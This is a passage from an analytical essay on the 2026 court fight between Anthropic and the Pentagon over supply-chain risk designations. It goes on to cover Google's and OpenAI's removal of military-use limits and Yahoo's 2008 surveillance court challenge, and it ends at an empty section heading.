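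If coverage followed the pattern of most media storms, the heaviest of it was over by early April, and later stories clustered around the few court dates. The appeals court in Washington heard argument on 19 May, and the next hearing in San Francisco was not until 30 July. Neither case had a trial with witnesses. Parloff, who live-posted the July hearing for the legal site Lawfare, explained that both sides wanted a final decision on the written record. Rulings on 27 August and 25 September then gave reporters two big stories within a month.

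These dates show when there was something to report, but they don't measure how much people read about it. Attention to AI in general also surged in September, for reasons mostly unrelated to military contracts, so the number of stories mentioning Anthropic would have risen that month even if interest in the Pentagon dispute had disappeared.

### Exclusion and cooperation in the spring

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused Anthropic's request to suspend Hegseth's second designation while the case over it continued. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s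 ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They weighed this against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict.

The Pentagon could therefore go on excluding Claude whatever happened in California. The court did agree to hear the case quickly.

Meanwhile, other officials were becoming friendlier towards Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. The August order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from about the same time that the White House budget office was preparing to give agencies access to Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, so part of the department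 was adopting Anthropic's newest model less than two months after Hegseth had called the company's products a danger. However, parts of the NSA lost access to a later version around June.

Anthropic's allies also continued to support it. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that twelve groups filed briefs supporting the company in March, and that all twelve filed again on 22 April, joined by three more. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) listed fifteen briefs for Anthropic, from retired officers, former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google among others, and one for the government. Publicity probably helped to recruit these groups, but they did not need it to continue their support, and having so many supporters did not win Anthropic the case.

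The argument on 19 May went badly for Anthropic. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. But the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

### A chance to retreat, and a new rule

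Hegseth could have backed down fairly discreetly in the spring. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March and let the company ask for reconsideration, and he could have withdrawn or narrowed the designation with a letter. He refused to do either on 3 June, during the long gap between hearings.

If fear of embarrassment had been the Pentagon's only reason for holding its position, early June would have been a good time to relent, though not a perfect one. The Washington judges were waiting for further briefs from both sides, due the next day, so they would have learned of a retreat at once and reporters soon afterwards. Anthropic was also about to return to the news, because the government used export controls that month to make it suspend two models. Still, Hegseth could have retreated then with far less embarrassment than in March, and he chose not to.

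In the same month, a presidential memo barred all AI vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on without the government's prior approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, had warned in March that a vendor might do this.

As Constantin describes it, the rule did not weaken Anthropic's two limits. A clause forbidding mass surveillance does not modify a model, and Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery. But the memo leaves the Pentagon with the awkward question of why it needed to exclude Anthropic altogether if a rule against tampering is good enough for other vendors. The department would have to answer that it did not trust Anthropic to obey the rule.

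The department kept moving to other vendors throughout. In early March, its chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by the start of September. The department missed that deadline. Constantin reports that in September its chief technology officer said about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Outsiders have no way to check the 90% figure.

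Lin's injunction blocked the wider penalties but did not prevent any of this, and the department kept switching for five months while it was in force.

### The California ruling

In her final decision on 27 August, Lin struck down the designation before her, Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled in favor of several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

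Her ruling relied heavily on documents that the public had not seen in March. By July the emails between Amodei and Michael were on the public docket. In one from January, Amodei explained his proposed safeguards in detail, stressing that they were based on how the models behave, not on any wish to second-guess the military.

The Pentagon's explanation shifted during the case. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders might well shut Claude off during a military operation. In a second sworn statement a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in future updates. By the summer the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Only "trust" then set Anthropic apart, and the evidence of distrust was mostly the company's comments in the press.

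Lin also found that the wrong person had assessed the risk. The department's rules require the assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract.

At the hearing, the judge asked the government's lawyer whether it could legally end a contract purely to stop public criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

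The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if those statements had been the real problem. Lin disagreed. She thought the government had been punishing Anthropic in public while negotiating in private, and wrote that the record "plausibly supports that Defendants would have quietly made a deal" once the punishment was over. On this reading, the Pentagon still wanted a deal in March despite the publicity, but the publicity gave it a reason to hurt Anthropic first.

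Critics of the ruling thought it gave too little weight to what a military needs from its suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which had filed the only brief supporting the government in Washington, agreed with Lin that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. That is a good reason not to buy from Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury also had to stop using Claude.

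### The Washington ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion, which Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes it at length.

The two courts were reviewing designations under different laws. Lin's case concerned section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, which covers sabotage by an "adversary". The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" and ends its list of forbidden conduct with a broader verb, to "manipulate" a product.

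The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates the product by shaping what Claude will and won't do when it trains each version, and that if Claude then declines a task, the manipulation has denied the department a function. In the majority's view, Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the law does not mention bad motives and the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

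Anthropic had replied that it has no back door or remote switch. The majority answered that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train.

Henderson, in dissent, argued that "manipulate" means something deceptive and deliberately subversive, because it appears alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also pointed out that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic must also accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

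Henderson's argument is stronger, though the majority's reading is not absurd. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading would let the secretary label nearly every AI vendor a supply-chain risk. The majority is right that a promise about the current model offers little protection against problems in later versions. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it and decides when to install it, as Lin noted, and it could refuse one that failed. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

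The danger the majority described was also separate from the clause the two sides fought over. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing, so removing them would not have changed how Claude behaved during a battle.

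### Why the courts disagreed about the same facts

The wording of the two laws explains why the courts could reject one designation and leave the other in place. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the difference in wording explains much less of the courts' disagreement on two constitutional questions.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
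|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely because Anthropic criticised it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to be heard first? | Yes, since nothing was urgent | No, since the department had to move quickly |
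| Result for the designation | Struck down | Upheld |

The free speech question depends largely on which speech the court considers. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting more regulation of AI, and found that it had not. That is probably correct, since Anthropic had supported regulation for years while holding a top-secret clearance. Lin considered narrower and more recent speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiation. Michael complains about that criticism repeatedly in his memo. Lin was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which referred to arrogance and "Leftwing nut jobs", whereas the Washington court was reviewing only the formal exclusion.

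On the right to be heard, the majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had presented its case between March and June, failed to persuade Hegseth, and so could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. This argument is slightly odd, because an official who has publicly called his decision final may be harder to persuade than one who hasn't announced anything, which is the reason for hearing people first.

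Politics may have played a part. President Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and President Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson is also a Republican appointee, so party alone does not predict the votes.

Together, the two rulings produced an outcome that neither side had asked for. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said the government would probably appeal. Military contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Claude remained barred from the Pentagon's own systems, including the parts that contractors build.

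On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nobody has found any hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), and that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions. The second argument is plausible on the right to be heard. In August the same court ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, because the Pentagon had labelled it a "Chinese military company" without giving it a proper chance to respond. Lin had relied on that case.

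The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings favouring the executive, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. If the full court denies the petition, Anthropic can still go to the Supreme Court, and the designation remains in force in the meantime.

### Whether the two positions held

Anthropic continued to state its position after public attention peaked. In September it said it remained confident in that position, and it still gave the same reasons for its two limits. Its tone was mild throughout, and after winning in August it spoke of working productively with the government.

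Anthropic also kept its terms, as far as the evidence goes. Lin treated it as undisputed that the military usage policy had always contained both limits. Her finding rests on statements made before the ruling, so it can't rule out a change in the autumn. Mythos is a bigger uncertainty. The NSA used that model in the spring, and a contract for a new model could easily omit an old limit without any change to the published policy. Only the agreement itself would show whether that happened.

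Supply is harder to judge. The military went on using Claude until the autumn, which is consistent with Anthropic's offer to keep supplying it under the two limits. This does not show whether the military kept to those limits, and Anthropic could not tell either, because it cannot see the military's prompts.

The fourth test is whether Anthropic could have avoided the penalties by giving in. Lin took the government's final arguments to mean that accepting its terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the penalties, since the Pentagon claimed to fear secret tampering whatever the contract said. If so, the penalties did not result from Anthropic keeping its two limits. The Washington majority, however, found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused the terms. The majority is more convincing, because Hegseth had told Amodei in person that the designation would follow if he didn't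 accept by Friday, and it is doubtful that Hegseth would have gone ahead after getting what he wanted.

Anthropic and the government disagree about how much the designation hurt the company. Anthropic says it cost billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing, according to Reuters. The government told Lin that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had both risen since March. Both may be true, since a fast-growing company can still lose a lot of business. Anthropic passes the test because it lost at least its military work.

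The Pentagon also held its position. It kept its demand for all lawful uses, turned down the request for reconsideration and defended both designations in court. Lin removed one of them, but the Pentagon did not withdraw it voluntarily. Its conduct was less consistent than its statements, since the NSA used Mythos and the Pentagon continued to rely on Claude for months. Holding its position also meant replacing a product whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite", which it could have kept by accepting two limits on things it said it did not want to do.

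### What kept them in place

Conviction explains much of Anthropic's conduct. The best evidence is Amodei's private emails, because he wrote them before he had much of an audience to impress. He gave the same reasons in them as he later gave in public. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so Anthropic presumably valued the limit in dispute more than the contract.

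However, the penalties put far more at risk than that contract was worth, and Anthropic's conviction might not have lasted nine months under the full penalties. Lin's injunction suspended most of them within a month, and customers elsewhere kept buying. In terms of the threshold model, the court reduced what Anthropic stood to lose by holding out just as the audience cost of giving in was presumably falling. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a company does when attention fades but the penalties remain in full.

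The Pentagon had its own reasons that did not depend on public attention. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged every other vendor to ask for one.

Litigation probably made both sides more rigid. Lin used Michael's friendly email of 4 March and the talks about Mythos as evidence that the government did not really fear Anthropic. Any Pentagon lawyer would conclude that a warm message to the company could be cited in a judgment. The lawsuits also gave each side a reason to wait, since either might get everything it wanted from a judge. The government appealed the March injunction but did not ask for an emergency order suspending it, and then both sides asked the appeals court in California to put that case on hold until the court in Washington had ruled. A European company might not have had this option because, as Constantin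 points out, it would have only its contract to rely on and no designation to challenge.

It is unclear whether the two sides ever resumed negotiations over the contract itself. Their last known exchange of draft clauses was on 4 March. By Anthropic's account, the White House talks in April concerned Mythos, which officials could discuss without reopening the argument about surveillance and weapons. Settlement talks would normally be confidential, so the lack of public reports is little evidence either way. The rehearing petition shows that the two sides had not settled the case by 13 October.

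Public attention seems to have had little effect on either side's position after March. Neither side gave way during the long gap between hearings, and neither changed course when the rulings of August and September put the dispute back in the news. We would expect this if something other than publicity was the reason both sides held their positions, and this reasoning doesn't depend on knowing exactly how far coverage fell.

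The Pentagon's reason to compromise also shrank every month as it moved work to other suppliers. It had much more to gain from accepting the two limits in February, when it had no ready substitute for Claude on classified networks, than in October. Even if the full court strikes down the remaining designation, Anthropic will only regain the right to compete for the work, and the department can keep buying from other companies.

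## Written limits revised later: Google and OpenAI on military use

Google and OpenAI once published broader limits on military work than the two Anthropic fought over. Both dropped those limits before the Pentagon began asking every vendor to accept the all-lawful-uses term.

A published policy is a weak commitment because the company that wrote it can change it without asking anyone. Google warned that its list of excluded uses "may evolve". When Google published the list, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not say how anyone would hold the company to it, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

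A contract is harder to change, since both parties have to agree, but outsiders usually can't read it. It also does little to protect third parties, because the vendor and the military can agree to drop a limit on surveillance without anyone else's consent.

When a company changes a published policy, it faces only the consequences that people who notice are willing to impose. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, argues that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". That is a fair description, but it doesn't explain what made Google's exclusions inconvenient after more than six years.

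### Project Maven and Google's pledge

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Working through another contractor, ECS Federal, helped hide Google's role until the technology site Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. According to The New York Times, more than 3,100 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen resigned.

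On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She said Google would not choose the project again because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Gizmodo reported her remarks, and Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduced them. Executives rarely attribute a decision to publicity so openly, although the backlash came from Google's own staff as well as the press.

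The Intercept (2018) found that Google had expected the Maven work it gave up to grow to $250 million a year, though its executives had played it down as a $9 million contract.

A week later Google published its AI Principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai said Google would still work with the military on noncombat matters such as veterans' health care and search and rescue.

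The weapons exclusion was narrower than the headlines suggested. Google's *AI Principles* applied it to technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. A general-purpose model that can write emails and help an analyst pick targets has no such principal purpose, so Google could have sold one to the military without clearly violating the exclusion.

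In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. It was not sure that the work would fit its principles, and it also objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier, according to Fortune (2018). The Pentagon later scrapped JEDI and in December 2022 divided its replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google accepted its share while the pledge was still in force, which suggests that the single-supplier plan had mattered at least as much as the principles.

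Employees protested again in 2021 over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, but Google kept the contract. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which workers, citizens or campaigners made demands about AI, including both Google protests. It finds that victories are often partial or reversible, and advises campaigners to keep up the pressure after a first win. The Maven protesters won, but they had no way to stop Google from revising the principles later.

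### How Google removed the exclusions

In February 2025 Google deleted the weapons and surveillance exclusions. It announced the new principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post about its annual report on the subject. They came after sections on the report and an updated safety framework. The post does not mention weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the new principles with the old ones to notice the deletions. Google still promised to respect "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which is similar to another of the old exclusions.

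Google gave two main reasons for the revision. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology with common standards from bodies such as the G7, and that democracies should lead in what was now a global competition for AI leadership. It concluded that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

Any comparison of how much coverage the pledge and its removal received is rough without a count of stories. The pledge followed three months of leaks, petitions and resignations, and gave that story a satisfying ending. The removal came in a corporate blog post, with no contract renewal or other deadline ahead to keep reporters interested. Those differences alone were probably enough to give the removal less coverage, even if editors thought it just as important.

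### How OpenAI dropped its ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the page without announcing the change. The new version still prohibited developing or using weapons but dropped the military ban. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change within two days.

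OpenAI first said it wanted the policies to be clearer and easier to read. This is hard to accept as the whole reason, because a ban on "military and warfare" is already clear. A spokesman then added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Within another week, OpenAI was reportedly working on software for the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2024).

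OpenAI's ban on military use may never have been firm. In 2023 OpenAI refused to say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs that military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. If they were, OpenAI's later revision brought its written terms into line with what it was already supplying.

The contracts that followed were harder for outsiders to track. Poulson, an independent journalist, reported that OpenAI had won a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command after recruiting the command's former chief, Paul Nakasone. He also complained of "crumbling" transparency for Other Transaction Agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon used the same kind of agreement for its July 2025 deals with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

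### An agreement rewritten in three days

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks late on 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI had been negotiating the terms since Wednesday of that week, according to the blogger thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI argued that the US military needs strong AI because potential adversaries are adopting it, and that a good outcome requires AI companies to work closely with the democratic process. OpenAI said it had hoped to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies, had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

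OpenAI claimed in its post that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Critics quickly found that the published wording allowed the government to buy and analyse data about Americans. Employees questioned the agreement in public, at least one senior employee resigned, and some customers switched to Claude. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar.

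On 2 March, three days after the announcement, OpenAI published stricter language on surveillance. The two sides had not yet formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In May, OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was still the one it had announced in early March, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*.

### OpenAI's description and the contract wording

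OpenAI's summary of its limits was simpler and stricter than the clauses it published. The table also includes details from contract papers the Pentagon later released.

| OpenAI's public description | Contract wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Original: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Amended: no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | The original left room for lawful bulk analysis. The amendment is much stricter, but depends on what counts as surveillance |
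| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | The clause doesn't apply where no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No decisions for which the same rules require a human's approval | The government's own rules set the limit |
| No use by the NSA and similar agencies without a new agreement | The published amendment doesn't mention them | OpenAI reports only that the department "affirmed" this |
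| OpenAI controls its own safety systems | OpenAI published no clause on this, and the Pentagon blacked out a related section | Outsiders can't check it |
| Cleared OpenAI engineers are "in the loop" as a safeguard | Engineers help government staff use the system, including in "warfighting support settings" | The known wording describes technical support rather than inspection |

OpenAI also said the contract tied its limits to current laws and policies, so a later change in the law could not loosen the limits. But the published clauses mostly just name the laws, and thezvi reports that nearly all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's interpretation. He thought the claim might hold for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by date, but that directive calls for testing, and he did not consider it much of a practical barrier.

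OpenAI relied partly on a technical restriction to limit the use of its models in weapons. It would run them only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This makes some uses harder, but a cloud model could still choose targets and send them to a weapon. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because the models would run in the cloud anyway.

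Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, tested the amended surveillance clause by imagining how an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer would read it. The clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which defines surveillance in terms of intercepting communications. The lawyer could argue that searching purchased location records intercepts nothing and is therefore not surveillance. The clause also forbids "tracking" and "monitoring", but the lawyer could say that both words imply watching somebody over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York would not count as either.

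This reading is strained, because the amendment explicitly covers purchased data and would have little purpose if searching that data never counted. Carson himself thought the new language was an improvement if both sides act in good faith, because it adds a restriction beyond existing law. The Pentagon had been refusing to accept such a restriction from Anthropic.

### The papers released in September

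In September 2026 The Intercept published the results of a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public the right to request government records. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers from the four companies, many of them heavily redacted.

One document defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". Signing it would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise not to supply models with the guardrails off. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the document was a draft. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and the Pentagon removed it.

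The evidence conflicts on whether the released document was the signed contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the records request excluded drafts and that nothing released was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days after that said the document was not the final version. A separate document shows that both sides signed an expanded contract with the same version number on 6 February, three weeks before the deal for classified networks.

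The 27 February contract has a section under the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out all the text in it and in another section called "System Oversight". The papers on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, where such a section would most likely appear.

The 27 February contract also predates the March amendments, so it cannot show whether the two sides signed them. OpenAI said in September that its signed agreement contained its three limits. That is probably true in some form, but no one can use the release to compare the signed wording with the clauses OpenAI published.

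Congress also had little information. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had reached agreements with eight AI companies while releasing "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". She had already written to the department about the subject in March (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*).

### Google's terms and the 2026 letter

On 27 April 2026 more than 560 Google employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work. Within hours The Information reported that Google had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

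The agreement states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google gets no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings if the government asks, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. These limits are therefore a preference that Google cannot enforce.

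Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought that OpenAI's contract gave at least some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance and that Google's gave none. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that the unpublished parts might undermine the guarantee.

The letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "shameful". Google did not change course. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

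Staff had less power than in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier protest. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal. Most people learned of it only when it was nearly complete, whereas the 2018 protesters had a contract renewal to oppose.

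Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is highly critical of military AI, worries about companies making decisions about war that should be a state's responsibility. Anyone who shares that worry might reasonably prefer Google's terms, which give the supplier no veto. But Khlaaf wants states to meet their obligations, and requiring a vendor to loosen its safety settings on request does nothing to ensure that they do.

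### Attention, competition or a change of mind

Fading attention does not explain when Google removed its exclusions. Coverage of Maven must have died down by 2019, yet the exclusions stayed for about six more years. Low attention probably made them easier to remove, but something else must have made Google want to remove them.

Google says it revised its limits because the world had changed. That could justify dropping the weapons exclusion, since a company that fears authoritarian rivals may reasonably decide to help arm democracies. It is a poor reason to drop a promise about surveillance that violates international norms. Competition is a better explanation, because it gave Google a reason to remove any exclusion that might prevent a sale. OpenAI had dropped its ban a year earlier, and Google won a Pentagon AI award five months after the change. The two motives are hard to separate without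 internal documents, and people at Google may sincerely have had both.

OpenAI's deletion of its ban on military use in 2024 had even less to do with fading attention, since the ban had not resulted from a public dispute. The company wanted work that the ban appeared to forbid, and said so. It did not restore the ban after the deletion was publicized.

In March 2026, by contrast, OpenAI tightened its terms three days after announcing them, on the point critics had raised. Altman admitted that the company had rushed, so the first version may have been careless rather than a deliberate concession. Still, OpenAI might not have found or fixed the problem without the outcry. It was also in a good position to ask for changes, because the Pentagon had just cut off its main supplier of classified AI and needed a replacement.

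Google faced much stronger competition by the time it agreed to its terms. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses term, and the government had shown what it might do to a company that refused. Companies may soon face the same pressure over civilian contracts. Lawfare describes a draft rule from the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, that would prohibit AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". If the rule took effect, a vendor's published usage policy would do very little to limit how any government customer used its systems.

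Google also faced less scrutiny than OpenAI had two months earlier, and it accepted weaker terms from the Pentagon. This is consistent with the idea that public attention helps companies get limits into a contract. But by April the Pentagon had more suppliers to choose from, so Google might not have got better terms even with as much publicity as OpenAI.

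## Disputes conducted out of public view: Yahoo in 2008 and AI model releases in 2026

In 2007 Yahoo began a fight with the US government that outsiders could not follow because the case was in a secret court, whereas Google's employees could read about the Pentagon deal they opposed. Yahoo could not win or lose public support by fighting, so its conduct shows what a company may do when publicity plays almost no part. The disputes over AI model releases in the summer of 2026 were less hidden. Anyone could see that a model had become unavailable or been released late, but companies and officials negotiated in private, and the government did not make the resulting rules public.

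### Yahoo's challenge in the surveillance court

The Protect America Act of 2007 let US officials order companies to help them spy on people believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. Yahoo received several of these orders and refused to obey them. According to ODNI (2014), the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, Yahoo argued mainly that the orders violated its customers' rights under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In November 2007 the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to force Yahoo to comply.

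On 25 April 2008 the court ruled for the government. It held that foreign intelligence was an exception to the usual warrant requirement, and that the government's procedures made the surveillance reasonable even when it incidentally picked up Americans' messages.

Yahoo appealed and asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime. On 9 May the government asked the court to hold Yahoo in civil contempt, which penalises a party until it obeys, and the court refused the suspension the same day. Yahoo filed a report on its compliance five days later. Feeney (2014) reported in *Yahoo faced steep fines for ignoring government data demands* that the government had threatened Yahoo during 2008 with a fine of $250,000 a day. Between the contempt motion and the appeal ruling on 22 August, the fine would have totalled about $26 million, even if the daily rate never rose.

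The appeals court accepted that Yahoo could defend its customers' rights but ruled that the directives had not violated them. Yahoo did not appeal to the Supreme Court.

It is fairer to say that Yahoo lost than that it backed down. Yahoo started complying with the order three months before it lost the appeal, but the court had refused to suspend the order, and Yahoo kept arguing that it was unlawful.

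### Resistance without an audience

In the threshold model, Yahoo's audience cost was close to zero, since hardly anyone would have known if it had obeyed the directives on the first day. It fought anyway, so it must have valued the position for other reasons. Its executives may also have worried that the surveillance would eventually become public, as it did.

At first, resisting cost Yahoo little more than legal fees. By May 2008 it faced a court order and the prospect of large fines, and it complied. The case shows that a company can resist without public support. It does not show how much a company will pay to do so, because a company under a court order has little lawful choice but to comply.

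Secrecy kept Yahoo from finding the allies Schattschneider would have told it to seek. Because the orders and the case were secret, its customers couldn't protest and other companies couldn't join its challenge. Even in court, the government showed some of its briefs and evidence only to the judges. The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, and Congress passed its replacement that July, while Yahoo's appeal was still pending. Yahoo couldn't tell the public what the old law had required of it, though the information would have been especially timely then.

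The government, meanwhile, showed documents from the case to other technology companies, with the court's permission, to persuade them to hand over customer information, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. The Intercept (2014) lists Google, YouTube, AOL and Skype among the companies that provided data to the surveillance programme, PRISM. A secret defeat can thus discourage other companies from resisting as effectively as a public one, but the company that lost gets no public sympathy.

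### What the later disclosure changed

In January 2009 the appeals court published a censored opinion whose title named no company. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about PRISM, and news reports named Yahoo as one of the companies supplying it with data. Yahoo then asked the court to unseal the case, according to The Next Web's *Yahoo reveals it faced $250,000 per day fines from the US* (2014).

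The government released the papers, about 1,500 pages, on 11 September 2014. Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, said they showed that "we had to fight every step of the way" (Lever, 2014, *US threatened Yahoo with huge fine over surveillance*).

The disclosure improved Yahoo's reputation and gave the public better information about how the court worked. It didn't undo the ruling, and Congress had replaced the law at issue six years earlier. ODNI used the occasion to make the government's case, pointing out that the new law required a judge, rather than the attorney general, to approve the targeting of an American abroad. Any later change in surveillance policy is hard to credit to Yahoo's papers, because Snowden's leak had already started the public debate over surveillance.

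### The export-control order of June 2026

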